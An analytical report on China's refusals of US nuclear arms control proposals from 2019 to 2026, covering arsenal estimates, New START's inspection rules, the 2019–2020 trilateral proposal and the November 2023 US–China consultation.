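# China's Refusals of US Nuclear Arms Control Proposals since 2019, and What They Imply for AI Disclosure

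## The arsenals, the treaties and the kinds of talks

Since 2019 the United States has repeatedly asked China to negotiate over nuclear weapons, and China has mostly refused. The first Trump administration wanted a three-way agreement limiting the American, Russian and Chinese arsenals, which China declined to join in 2019 and again in 2020. Chinese and American officials held one consultation on arms control in November 2023, but in July 2024 Beijing suspended the follow-up over US arms sales to Taiwan. On 19 November 2026 Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no weapons limits or timetable. Washington now also wants Beijing to share information about its AI systems, and China's nuclear refusals are an obvious starting point for predicting its answer.

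### The three arsenals

China has never published the number of its warheads, so every figure for its arsenal is an outside estimate. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates the world's arsenals each January. The 2020 numbers below come from SIPRI's *Nuclear weapon modernization continues but the outlook for arms control is bleak* (2020), and the 2026 numbers come from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook. The projection is the Pentagon's, from December 2025.

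| | Total inventory, Jan 2020 | Deployed, Jan 2020 | Total inventory, Jan 2026 | Military stockpile, Jan 2026 | Deployed, Jan 2026 | Pentagon projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5,800 | 1,750 | 5,042 | 3,700 | 1,770 | – |
| Russia | 6,375 | 1,570 | 5,420 | 4,400 | 1,796 | – |
| China | 320 | none counted | 620 | 620 | about 34 | over 1,000 by 2030 |

A country's total inventory is all its intact warheads, including retired ones awaiting dismantling. Its military stockpile leaves out the retired warheads and includes only those it could use. Deployed warheads are the part of the stockpile that sits on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The rest are in central storage, and crews would have to prepare them and load them onto launchers before use.

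The ratio of US to Chinese warheads depends heavily on which warheads are counted. It is about eight to one for total inventory (down from about eighteen to one in 2020), about six to one for military stockpile and about fifty to one for deployed warheads. China's deployed count is small because it has traditionally stored warheads apart from missiles. Kristensen and Korda based their estimate of 34 deployed warheads partly on US reports of higher readiness and on private remarks by US officials that Chinese submarines may carry nuclear warheads on patrol, and they attach "considerable uncertainty" to it.

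SIPRI's estimates for the two dates are not strictly comparable either, because SIPRI revises its estimates every year and treats the newest as replacing all the older ones. How fast China's arsenal has grown therefore depends on whose starting figure is used. The Pentagon's estimates, compared in *World's Fastest Nuclear Force Ramp-Up* (Erickson, 2025), rose from the "low 200s" around 2020 to the "low 600s" through 2024, roughly a tripling. By SIPRI's estimates, the arsenal has nearly doubled since January 2020. Zhang (2026) writes in *China's Nuclear Buildup* that it has more than doubled since 2019, which fits SIPRI's estimate of 290 for that year.

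The various estimates of about 600 warheads also support one another less than they seem to. Kristensen and Korda also lead the nuclear project at the Federation of American Scientists, so the SIPRI and Federation figures are in effect one estimate. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that they can reproduce the Pentagon's number from the forces visible in open sources only by assigning up to 160 warheads to China's new missile silos. Their 620 must therefore include many warheads for missiles that China is still fielding. The US figure is firmer because Washington declassified a count of 3,748 stockpiled warheads as of September 2023, as El Cronista reported in *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* (2026).

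The Pentagon has projected since 2021 that China will have over 1,000 warheads by 2030. *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda, 2026) calls this increasingly plausible, and notes that the Pentagon has not repeated its projection of about 1,500 by 2035 since the 2022 edition of its report. To grow from 620 warheads in January 2026 to 1,000, China would have to add about 75 to 95 a year, depending on whether "by 2030" means the start or the end of that year. By SIPRI's estimates it added about 20 in 2025, and the Pentagon reported slower production in 2024. However, Kristensen and colleagues judge that China's existing plutonium and highly enriched uranium would be enough for about 1,000 warheads, and China has built three fields with room for up to 320 missile silos.

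American projections have been both too high and too low. In 1999 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China might have more than 460 warheads by 2020, about twice the Pentagon's 2020 estimate. In 2020 the Pentagon expected the stockpile to double over the next decade, but by its own count that took about two years. So 1,000 is a reasonable figure for planning, but it is not certain. SIPRI noted in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that even if China passes 1,000, its stockpile will be only about a quarter the size of the current American or Russian one.

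### New START, and how its inspections worked

New START was the last treaty to limit the two largest arsenals. Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed it in 2010. It covered strategic weapons, meaning the long-range ones, and the Congressional Research Service, in *The New START Treaty*, gives the ceilings for each country:

- 1,550 deployed warheads;
- 700 deployed intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers;
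- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers in all, deployed or not.

New START's counting rules matter for any comparison with China. The treaty counted the actual warheads on each deployed missile but only one per deployed bomber, regardless of how many bombs were stored nearby. SIPRI's figure of 1,770 deployed US warheads therefore does not imply a breach. It consists of about 1,370 on ballistic missiles, about 300 at bomber bases, and shorter-range bombs in Europe, which the treaty did not cover. The treaty did not cover stored warheads either. The Arms Control Association's *China's Stance on Nuclear Arms Control and New START* (2019) applied the same rules to China and counted 20 warheads, one for each of 20 bombers and none for missiles, when China had about 290.

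Each side could make 18 on-site inspections a year. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's summary, *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, "Type One" inspections went to sites with deployed weapons and "Type Two" inspections to sites that held only non-deployed ones. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes the procedure for a Type One visit. The two governments first exchanged lists of how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile at short notice and counted its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, but the number had to remain evident. Since neither side knew which missile the other would pick, extra warheads on any missile might be discovered. Between visits, the two governments sent each other regular data updates, notices of changes and flight data from up to five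 test launches a year, and each watched the other by satellite.

New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and did not resume before the treaty ended. The two governments extended the treaty for five years in February 2021, but two years later Russia suspended its participation, while claiming that it would still respect the limits. The U.S. State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) states that American officials could not determine whether Russia had kept to the warhead limit throughout 2024. SIPRI estimates that Russia had about 1,596 warheads on ballistic missiles in January 2026, which would be slightly over the limit even without counting bombers. The estimate relies on open sources and has a margin of error, and by then inspectors could not check the actual number.

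New START expired on 5 February 2026, and no treaty now caps the US, Russian or Chinese nuclear arsenal. Trump had turned down Putin's offer to keep respecting the treaty's central limits while the two sides worked out a successor (Daryl Kimball, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*, Arms Control Today, 2026). His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called for a new era of arms control that includes China.

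### What Article VI requires

China does have one legal duty to negotiate, under the 1968 Nonproliferation Treaty. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China), and all its other parties forgo nuclear weapons. In return, Article VI obliges each party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on effective measures to end the nuclear arms race at an early date and to achieve nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty on general and complete disarmament under international control. The article contains no numbers or firm deadline, and it does not settle which countries should go first.

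That last gap gives both governments an argument. Washington can point out that Article VI applies to every party, and that Kristensen and colleagues assess China to be the only one of the five significantly increasing its arsenal, though they add that the other four arsenals are growing too. Beijing answers that the countries with large arsenals have a "special and primary responsibility" to disarm. Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, used the phrase and called it a broad international consensus in remarks that UA.News relayed in *China calls participation in disarmament talks unfair* (2026). The phrase is not in Article VI, but the United States weakened its own case by letting New START lapse without a replacement. The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty could not agree on a final document at their review conference in May 2026, the third such failure in a row.

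### Four kinds of talks

"Arms control talks" can mean anything from an afternoon's exchange of views to years of bargaining over warhead limits. The four kinds distinguished here are listed from least to most binding, though the boundaries between them are not perfectly sharp.

A **consultation** is an official exchange of views with no mandate to agree on anything. China held one with the United States in November 2023, and since 2010 it has also taken part in the P5 process, the irregular nuclear consultations among the five recognised nuclear powers. China therefore did not refuse bilateral consultation in 2023, but it did in July 2024, when it suspended the follow-up.

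**Risk reduction** means measures that make accidental or unintended nuclear use less likely without limiting how many weapons anyone has. In November 2024, four months after that suspension, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China thus accepted a risk-reduction measure in the same year that it refused consultations. But no official discussions have followed, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation. The Shenzhen pledge of 2026 is also a risk-reduction measure.

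**Transparency measures** give another government facts about one's forces, such as their size, their location or the date of a test. In September 2024 China notified the United States, France and some other countries before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific, its first such test there since 1980. It did not notify Japan or the Philippines. Yet in December 2025 the Pentagon reported that Beijing had "no appetite" for a standing arrangement under which the two countries would announce launches to each other. Both statements can be true. China gave a notice once, to recipients of its own choosing, and would not take on a duty to give the next one. (A launch notice also lowers the risk of a false alarm, so it could count as risk reduction. What it hands over is information, and that is the reason to put it here.)

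**Arms limitation** talks are negotiations meant to end in agreed caps or cuts, usually with verification like New START's. China has consistently refused these. In May 2019 Trump said that China "very much would like to be a part of that deal", but in July a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Geng Shuang, ruled out three-way disarmament negotiations. When New START expired in February 2026, another spokesman, Lin Jian, said that China would not join such negotiations "at this stage" (quoted in Outlook India, 2026). A headline that China "refuses nuclear talks" is accurate about arms limitation talks but misleading about most other kinds.

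### Timeline, 2019 to November 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 May 2019 | Trump says China wants to join a three-way nuclear deal |
| 16 July 2019 | China rules out trilateral disarmament negotiations |
| 2 August 2019 | The US–Russian treaty on intermediate-range missiles ends |
| 22 June 2020 | The United States and Russia open arms control talks in Vienna without China |
| 8 July 2020 | Fu Cong, China's chief arms control official, says China would join if the United States came down to its level |
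| 3 February 2021 | The United States and Russia extend New START for five years |
| 3 January 2022 | The five recognised nuclear powers declare that a nuclear war cannot be won |
| 21 February 2023 | Russia suspends its participation in New START |
| 6 November 2023 | China and the United States hold an arms control consultation in Washington |
| 17 July 2024 | China suspends the consultations over US arms sales to Taiwan |
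| 25 September 2024 | China test-fires an intercontinental missile into the Pacific after notifying some countries |
| 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi affirm human control over nuclear use |
| 27 November 2025 | China publishes a white paper on arms control |
| 23 December 2025 | The Pentagon repeats its projection of over 1,000 Chinese warheads by 2030 |
| 5 February 2026 | New START expires |
| February 2026 | China declines to join disarmament negotiations "at this stage" |
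| February 2026 | The United States accuses China of a nuclear test explosion in June 2020; China denies it |
| 22 May 2026 | The Nonproliferation Treaty review conference ends without a final document |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump, Xi and Putin issue the Shenzhen declaration |

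## The arsenal-size condition and the trilateral proposal of 2019–2020

The trilateral proposal, the US plan to bring China into arms limitation talks with Russia, took shape in April 2019. That month, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Rejects Any Involvement in Nuclear Arms Limitation Talks* (2020), US officials began to seek a new agreement with Moscow and showed interest in adding Beijing. John Bolton, then Trump's national security adviser, justified the plan in a May interview quoted by the Arms Control Association, saying that Cold War-style two-sided bargaining made no sense in a "multipolar nuclear world" and that China, outside any framework, could "build up to an unlimited level".

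### Invitations and refusals, 2019 to June 2020

Trump claimed on 3 May 2019 that China wanted to join, but the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Geng Shuang refused on 16 July. American and Russian diplomats met in Geneva the next day (U.S. State Department, 2020). *What's in it for China?* (Perkovich, 2019) reports that Beijing declined an invitation to discuss arms control with them there.

Officials still kept talking to each other. A week after Geneva, Christopher Ford, a US assistant secretary of state, visited Fu Cong, who ran the Foreign Ministry's arms control department. The ministry's two-sentence notice of the meeting, *Director-General of the Department of Arms Control of the Foreign Ministry* (2019), mentions only "nonproliferation and other topics of common concern" as subjects.

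On 6 August 2019, four days after the US–Russian treaty on intermediate-range missiles ended, Fu said that China had "no interest" in trilateral reductions and that expecting it to take part "at this stage" would be neither reasonable nor fair (China's Foreign Ministry, *Briefing by Mr. FU Cong*, 2019). Asked whether Trump had misunderstood Beijing, Fu would not call the president wrong, but said China did not think it was "even in a position to participate". When asked what conditions would bring China in, he gave no number, but said the United States and Russia should keep their treaties and cut further to "create conditions" for others. He also confirmed that the refusal extended to any successor to New START.

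Trend reported that later in 2019 Ford made a smaller proposal, formally inviting China to begin a two-way "strategic security dialogue" on nuclear risk reduction and arms control. What happened to the invitation became public only in November 2020, in a quarrel at a European Union conference. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Statement by Director-General FU Cong at the EU Non-proliferation and Disarmament Conference* (2020), Fu told Ford it was untrue that China had never responded. Fu said he and Marshall Billingslea, Trump's special envoy for arms control, had exchanged several rounds of letters and had one phone call, which was "not very pleasant". He said he had offered virtual talks because of the pandemic, but Billingslea had insisted on meeting in person. This is one participant's account, but it is specific, and he gave it in front of the American best placed to contradict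 it. If it is right, China was open to a bilateral consultation in 2020, but the two sides failed to agree on how to hold it.

When Trump renewed the trilateral proposal in March 2020, China's Foreign Ministry refused again and offered discussions among the five recognised nuclear powers instead. Billingslea then arranged to meet his Russian counterpart in Vienna on 22 June, and wanted China to attend. On 9 June Hua Chunying, another ministry spokeswoman, called American professions of good faith "extremely ridiculous and even surreal", DW reported. Billingslea replied on Twitter that great-power status requires great-power responsibility. On 11 June Hua repeated that China had no intention of joining and added that it was "not yet the right timing", according to the ministry's transcript. Fu answered Billingslea's argument in October, saying that China did not aspire to be a superpower,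 "least of all, in the nuclear field".

When the Vienna talks opened, Billingslea tweeted a photograph of empty seats behind Chinese flags and wrote that China was "a no-show". CNN noted that nobody had expected China to come.

### "The next day"

At another briefing on 8 July 2020, Fu said China had no interest in joining trilateral talks because the US arsenal was about 20 times the size of China's, according to a Reuters report carried by Malay Mail (2020). He said that if the United States was ready to "come down to the Chinese level", China would be happy to take part "the next day". American officials seized on this offer, but Fu had immediately added, "But actually, we know that's not going to happen."

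Billingslea responded at an online forum the same day, citing "positive indications and evolutions in the Chinese position" and saying that it sounded "a little like we're pre-negotiating". On 9 July Morgan Ortagus, the State Department's spokeswoman, went further and welcomed "China's commitment to engage in arms control negotiations". She said Billingslea would invite China to Vienna and recommended that China also meet with Russia.

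The Chinese embassy in Washington replied that China had "no interest". On 10 July Zhao Lijian, a third Foreign Ministry spokesman, said the American statement reminded him of a Chinese expression for "a bright person who plays dumb". He said China opposed trilateral negotiations "and the US knows it only too well" (China's Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on July 10, 2020*, 2020).

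Zhao was right that Fu had been misread. Fu had made a conditional offer and added that the United States would not meet the condition. Ortagus repeated the offer without the condition. Billingslea was more accurate when he spoke of a willingness to negotiate "with some preconditions", but neither he nor Ortagus asked the obvious question of what number Fu had in mind.

### A condition or a refusal?

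The answers in three official statements from 2020 are more alike than they seem. Fu said "the next day", Ambassador Cui Tiankai was quoted, probably inaccurately, as saying "not yet the right time", and Geng, by then posted to the United Nations, said "never".

Cui spoke by video to the Aspen Security Forum on 4 August. The Jamestown Foundation attributes the quotation "not yet the right time" to him, but the phrase does not appear in the *Transcript of Ambassador Cui Tiankai's Interview at the 2020 Aspen Security Forum* (2020), published by iGCU, an institute at Peking University. It seems to come from Xinhua (2020), the state news agency, which opened its report of the interview with a paraphrase very similar to Hua's line of 11 June. In the transcript, Cui restates Fu's condition by recalling that his colleagues had asked whether the United States would cut its arsenal to China's size.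 If so, he says, "we can start real negotiation".

On 12 October, Geng told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that China would "never participate in such a negotiation" and would never accept "coercion or blackmail". "Such" referred to the American proposal, which he had just described as a trick by Washington to shirk its own duties. He also based the refusal on "the huge gap" between the arsenals, which could close. Three days later, Fu told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that China would be "happy to join" if the United States committed itself to cutting its arsenal to a level "comparable" to China's, though "maybe not in my lifetime". The ministry published the whole conversation as *Director-General FU Cong's Interview with Kommersant* (2020), which it would hardly have done if Geng's "never" had replaced the condition on arsenal size.

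The statements fit together best if China was refusing the American format outright and attaching a condition to a separate, wider negotiation. Zhao did both in his answer of 10 July, opposing the trilateral talks and then saying that deep US cuts would "create conditions for other nuclear-weapon states" to join multilateral ones. This reading does not fit perfectly, because Fu gave both his "happy to" answers when discussing the trilateral proposal.

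Fu's condition was in practice a refusal, for as far ahead as anyone in office in 2020 could plan. He did not expect the United States to make the cuts, and because China does not publish the size of its arsenal, Washington could not have told when it had cut enough. The condition still helped Beijing, because it let China stay out of the talks without giving up its declared support for disarmament, and it left Washington to act next.

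The condition had also become stricter. In its 2010 defence white paper, China asked the largest nuclear powers for drastic reductions that were verifiable, legally binding and irreversible, after which others could join. The United States and Russia might claim to have done much of this already. According to figures Fu gave in the Kommersant interview, each had up to 30,000 warheads in the Cold War and had since cut that number by 80 per cent, to about 6,000. Equality with China is a much harder condition to meet than "drastic" cuts, and Chinese officials used both conditions within the same week in July 2020.

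### The argument, one premise at a time

Fu argued that China's arsenal was far smaller than those of the United States and Russia, and that the countries with the largest arsenals bear a "special and primary responsibility" for disarmament. On this view, a small nuclear power need not join them yet. Fu also argued that the invitation was insincere, a pretext for leaving New START.

China had far fewer nuclear warheads than the United States in 2020 on any count. But Washington was also worried about missiles, and China had the larger force in one important class. Billingslea said that China had built between 1,000 and 2,000 medium-range ballistic and cruise missiles while the treaty on intermediate-range missiles barred the United States and Russia from having ground-launched ones. Fu had argued in 2019 that missiles of that range could not reach the American homeland, so the United States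 "should have the least to worry about". That answers the concern about the US mainland, but not the concern about US bases and allies in Asia. Perkovich adds that fewer than 100 of China's land-based ballistic missiles in this class could carry nuclear warheads.

The gap between China's arsenal and those of the United States and Russia is also a better argument against equal ceilings than against negotiating. Thomas Countryman, chairman of the Arms Control Association's board, told a House subcommittee in July 2019 that bringing China under New START's limits would mean either endorsing a fivefold increase in its stockpile or cutting American and Russian deployments to China's level. Robert Gates, a former US defence secretary, said in June 2020 that the Chinese had "no incentive whatsoever" to take part, and that an agreement at equal levels would authorise them to build "far more" weapons.

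Li Bin, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thought China should consider joining a new treaty if it counted total arsenals instead of deployed weapons, because this would show the commitment China expected from the United States and Russia. Daryl Kimball, the Arms Control Association's director, suggested extending New START and asking China to freeze its total while the United States and Russia reduced theirs.

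An unnamed nuclear expert in Beijing told Perkovich in an interview that China should accept the invitation and ask Washington and Moscow to come down to 600 warheads each, roughly the number he thought China would have if it doubled its arsenal. In return, China would promise not to build up to that number. Perkovich replied that neither government would consider the idea and that the US Senate would never ratify it. The expert wanted China to go anyway, to show the world "where the real nuclear problems are", but he doubted that China's leaders would, because they feared that agreeing on one issue would only lead the Americans to demand more. SIPRI's estimate for January 2026 is 620 warheads, so China has probably passed the ceiling that he thought it could offer.

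Fu traces the principle of special responsibility to past review conferences of the Nonproliferation Treaty and to the final document of the UN General Assembly's first special session on disarmament, held in 1978. The principle is real, but in 1978 the assembly placed a special responsibility on all the nuclear-weapon states, particularly those with the most important arsenals, so China has a share of it.

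Billingslea preferred to rely on Article VI, saying in October 2020 that China was "perilously close to violating" its duty to negotiate in good faith. This legal charge was weak, because the article does not require a country to accept any particular format, and China was offering talks among the five recognised nuclear powers, which could at least be described as a start. China's own reading is also weak. If a duty binds every party, one of them can hardly meet it by waiting indefinitely for two others to finish. As evidence of good faith, Fu usually cites China's part in negotiating the treaty that bans all nuclear tests. China has signed but not ratified that treaty, and he blames American talk of new tests for this.

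Even if the countries with the most weapons should cut first, China could take part in talks for years before accepting any limit, and could use that time to demand those cuts. Fu therefore needed a reason why attending would itself be unfair. His best one was that Washington was asking no other country in China's position to attend. He said in 2019 that France and Britain also refused to join reductions while the gap in arsenal size was so large, and he told Kommersant that it made more sense to class China with them than with the United States and Russia.

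Fu's comparison with France was fair at the time, since SIPRI estimated that China had 320 warheads in January 2020 and France had 290. Russia wanted Britain and France included if China was. Trump himself conceded on 30 July 2020 that China was "a much lesser nuclear power" and said that he would deal with Russia first. The comparison with France is weaker now, because China's total has nearly doubled since Fu made it.

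Critics outside China, as well as Beijing, claimed that Washington was looking for a way out of New START. Countryman told Congress that a three-way deal was not realistic before the treaty was due to expire in February 2021, and concluded that the demand was "a deliberate 'poison pill'". CNN reported the same suspicion among other critics a year later. The way Washington handled the proposal supports them. The Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Arms Control Working Groups Meet* records that Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, complained on 10 July 2020 that the Americans had not "put on paper anything" about a multilateral format. When Perkovich asked administration officials in 2019 what they might offer China in return, none had an idea. Billingslea meanwhile made China's involvement a condition of extending New START. The flags in Vienna also seem intended more to accuse China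 than to invite it to talks.

But some people in Washington did want limits on China for their own sake. James Anderson, then the Pentagon's acting policy chief, wrote in July 2020 that China need not be part of an extended New START, but he worried about renewing the treaty with no path to a wider process. Ford's bilateral invitation does not fit a plan to kill the treaty either. Tong Zhao, a Carnegie scholar who follows Chinese nuclear policy, raises a problem that exists whatever anyone's secret motives were. In *View From Beijing* (2020), he asks why Beijing would help if Washington keeps presenting arms control as a tool for competing with it.

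Even if the pretext charge was fair, it cannot have been what kept China out. In February 2021 the Biden administration gave Russia the extension that Zhao Lijian had asked for, without demanding that China join, so the charge no longer applied. China's position did not change. Fu had told Kommersant in October 2020 that China refused because of the disparity in arsenals, and had cited the damage to US credibility from the American habit of leaving treaties as a secondary reason.

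### What "China's level" would require

Fu's ratio of 20 to 1 matches the estimates then in circulation, about 6,000 American warheads and 300 Chinese ones. There is no official Chinese figure. In the Kommersant interview, Fu cited the Pentagon's estimate that China had a number in the "low 200s", which would make the ratio nearer 30 to 1. Although his case rested on the size of the gap, he declined to confirm that estimate or any other figure.

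SIPRI's ratio of total inventories has since fallen from 18 to 1 to 8 to 1, mostly because China built more warheads. Had China's arsenal stayed at 320, the ratio would have fallen only to about 16 to 1, as the United States dismantled retired warheads. The absolute gap has narrowed much less, from about 5,500 warheads to about 4,400. A Chinese official can therefore fairly say that the disparity remains huge, even though the ratio has more than halved.

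The size of the cut that the arsenal-size condition demands depends on what the two sides count and when. The table shows the cut for the United States, calculated from SIPRI's figures and, in the last row, the Pentagon's projection for 2030.

| What is counted | United States | China | US cut needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total inventory, January 2020 | 5,800 | 320 | 94% |
| Total inventory, January 2026 | 5,042 | 620 | 88% |
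| Military stockpile, January 2026 | 3,700 | 620 | 83% |
| Deployed warheads, January 2026 | 1,770 | about 34 | 98% |
| Total inventory, if China reaches 1,000 and the US total stays the same | 5,042 | 1,000 | 80% |

Chinese officials have not said which of these they mean. Czech Leaders' *Triangularity of Nuclear Arms Control*, reprinted from the Russian journal Russia in Global Affairs, raises the same problem. If only strategic weapons count, Russia and the United States would have to cut by 65 to 75 per cent from New START's ceiling of 1,550, and if all warheads count, by at least 90 per cent. The smaller cuts would leave each of them with roughly 390 to 540 warheads, more than SIPRI estimated China had in 2020, so they would not strictly bring either country down to China's level. Fu's word "comparable" is even less precise. Nobody outside the Chinese government can say whether 1,000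 American warheads against 620 Chinese ones would meet the condition.

The condition is odd because China can bring it closer to being met by building warheads, as the last row of the table suggests. Each warhead it adds reduces the cut it is asking of the United States and Russia. Fu said in 2019 that China would "never aspire to reach the level" of those two countries, and SIPRI's numbers are so far consistent with that. But because the condition concerns only relative size, it does not limit China's arsenal.

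China's secrecy about the size of its arsenal is a bigger obstacle than the gap in numbers. Fu defended the secrecy in the same Kommersant interview. China promises to use nuclear weapons only after a nuclear attack, so its deterrent depends on enough warheads surviving that attack to strike back. An adversary that knew the exact number could work out how many weapons it would need to destroy most of them on the ground, and how many interceptors it would need to stop the rest. Some uncertainty about its size therefore helps protect a small force. Fu added that American missile defences and plans for intermediate-range missiles in Asia made this uncertainty more necessary.

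That argument is coherent for a country with 200 or 300 warheads, but it weakens as the arsenal grows. It also makes China's condition hard to apply, because the United States could not know it had come down to China's level unless China disclosed that level, which Fu said China could not do. If Washington cut to 620 warheads based on SIPRI's estimate, Beijing could reply that its arsenal was smaller, and no Chinese figure would exist to contradict it. In 2020 the American estimates alone ranged from the low 200s to the 1,000 or so that, according to Kommersant's interviewer, Billingslea had mentioned. China could avoid this problem by naming a target, say 500 warheads, without revealing its own total, but neither Fu nor Cui named one.

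### The same answer in 2025 and 2026

Trump returned to the subject in the summer of 2025, saying that Russia was ready for denuclearisation and that he thought China would be too, as Vedomosti recalled in *Китай счел нереалистичным требование США по ядерному разоружению* (2026). That August, Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, replied that asking China to join such talks was neither reasonable nor realistic.

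Almost the same exchange took place in October 2026. Trump told Newsmax on 15 October that the United States was talking to Russia about denuclearisation "and also" to China. The next day Mao Ning replied for the ministry that asking China to join "so-called disarmament negotiations" at this stage was unfair, unreasonable and impossible, as Lianhe Zaobao reported in *中国回应无核化* (2026). Vedomosti, quoting TASS, translates the last word as "unrealistic", which is softer than the Chinese. Geng had called the idea "unfair, unreasonable and infeasible" in 2020. Mao did not say whether any talks like those Trump described were taking place.

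Mao also said that China's forces were not of the same magnitude as the American and Russian ones, as Hua had said in June 2020. Taken literally, an order of magnitude is a factor of ten. By SIPRI's totals, Hua's claim was true in that sense, but Mao's is not, because the ratio has fallen to about 8 to 1. For deployed warheads it is still about 50 to 1. The Chinese phrase is looser than the mathematical one, and 8 to 1 is still a wide gap. But the ministry has kept the same wording while the ratio of totals halved, and it has never said at what ratio the wording would change.

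Mao left out parts of Fu's position. With New START gone, she did not accuse Washington of using a pretext to escape it, and she did not repeat the promise to join "the next day". On the same day Li Chijiang, China's disarmament ambassador, told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that "the state with the largest nuclear arsenal" should make "drastic and substantive reductions", according to Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026). Li applied the test of the 2010 white paper and did not mention equality. He did not name the state, but he criticised it for seeking "the world's most robust, credible and modern nuclear deterrent", a phrase from the US national security strategy of 2025, although SIPRI estimates that Russia has the largest arsenal.

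## The consultation of November 2023

In 2019 and 2020 China turned down a three-way negotiation over limits. In 2023 the Biden administration asked only for a two-way conversation, which took place on 6 November.

### Sullivan's offer and the thaw

In a speech on 2 June 2023, Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, proposed separate arms control discussions with Russia and with China "without preconditions" (Sullivan 2023, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan for the Arms Control Association*). He dropped the three-way format that Beijing had objected to, and he did not ask China to accept any limit before talks began. He complained that Beijing would not "compartmentalize", meaning keep nuclear stability talks going despite other disputes between the two governments. He called this practice the bedrock of nuclear security for decades. The opposite practice,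 linkage, makes talks on one subject depend on the other side's conduct on another.

In making the offer, Sullivan warned that "without preconditions" did not mean "without accountability", and that the limits Washington could accept after New START would depend on the size of China's buildup. Chinese officials could fairly suspect that Washington wanted the talks to lead to limits on China. Sullivan suggested more modest steps for the five recognised nuclear powers to take together, including crisis channels, openness about doctrine and budgets, and an agreement to announce missile launches in advance. He called launch notices "simply common sense" and pointed out that China already had such an agreement with Russia.

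Beijing's first public answer repeated its usual argument about arsenal size. In *Nuclear arms control involving China, Russia and the United States*, a chapter of SIPRI's 2024 yearbook, Wan reports that Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, cited the gap in nuclear strength and said "the time is not ready yet" for China to join negotiations. But Liu did not rule out the discussions that Sullivan had offered.

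Washington had sought such talks before. In 2021, according to the South China Morning Post, Sullivan said that Biden and Xi had agreed to "look to begin to carry forward discussion on strategic stability". Two years later, The Diplomat (2023) noted that the two governments still had no dedicated official channel for discussing an arms race or escalation risks.

The wider relationship between the two countries changed between June and November 2023. In February the United States had shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, and Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, had called off a trip to Beijing, which he made in June instead. On 16 September Sullivan met Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, in Malta, where they agreed on consultations about the Asia-Pacific, maritime affairs and foreign policy, according to Fudan University in Shanghai. Arms control was added only in late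 October, when Wang Yi visited Washington and, in Wan's account, officials spoke of further consultations "to include arms control". CGTN's *China, U.S. to hold arms control, non-proliferation consultations* (2023) reported that the Foreign Ministry spokesman Wang Wenbin confirmed on 2 November a meeting "at the director-general level" for the following week. Biden and Xi were due to meet in San Francisco on 15 November.

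### Two accounts of one meeting

Mallory Stewart, the US assistant secretary of state for arms control, met Sun Xiaobo, who now held Fu Cong's old post, in Washington on 6 November. Stewart described the meeting five months later in an interview, *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control* (Kimball and Giacomo 2024). She had brought officials from several US agencies, and the Chinese had done the same "to a certain degree". Each side asked the other questions, and the Chinese made no proposals.

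A senior US official was blunter the day after the meeting. Quoted anonymously in Reuters' *US says China reveals little in arms control talks*, the official said holding the meeting was "in and of itself constructive" but would not call it substantive, because that word "implies more of a back-and-forth than occurred".

The State Department published its statement on 7 November, and Kuramitsu (2023) quotes its main lines in *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks*. The Chinese account, *China and the United States Hold Consultations on Arms Control and Non-proliferation* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), is dated 8 November. Both governments called the discussion candid and in-depth, but their accounts otherwise overlap very little.

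| Subject | US State Department | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese nuclear transparency | Asked for more | Not mentioned |
| Practical measures to reduce strategic risks | Asked for "substantive engagement" | Not mentioned |
| Avoiding an "unconstrained arms race" | Stressed | Not mentioned |
| Outer space | A domain of strategic risk | "Outer space security" |
| Nonproliferation | Mentioned in general terms | The Nonproliferation Treaty; nonproliferation and export control |
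| Cooperation among the five nuclear powers | Not mentioned | Listed |
| Nuclear security (protecting nuclear material) | Not mentioned | Listed |
| Biological and chemical weapons conventions | Not mentioned | Listed |
| "Regular arms control" | Not mentioned | Listed |
| Mutual respect; sovereignty, security and development interests | Not mentioned | Stressed |
| Keeping up communication | Mentioned | Mentioned |

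The State Department wrote mostly about what the Americans had asked for, while the ministry listed the agenda and set out China's principles, so a subject missing from one account may still have come up. The State Department says the American side emphasised its request for transparency, so Sun's delegation must have heard it, but the ministry chose to leave it out of its account.

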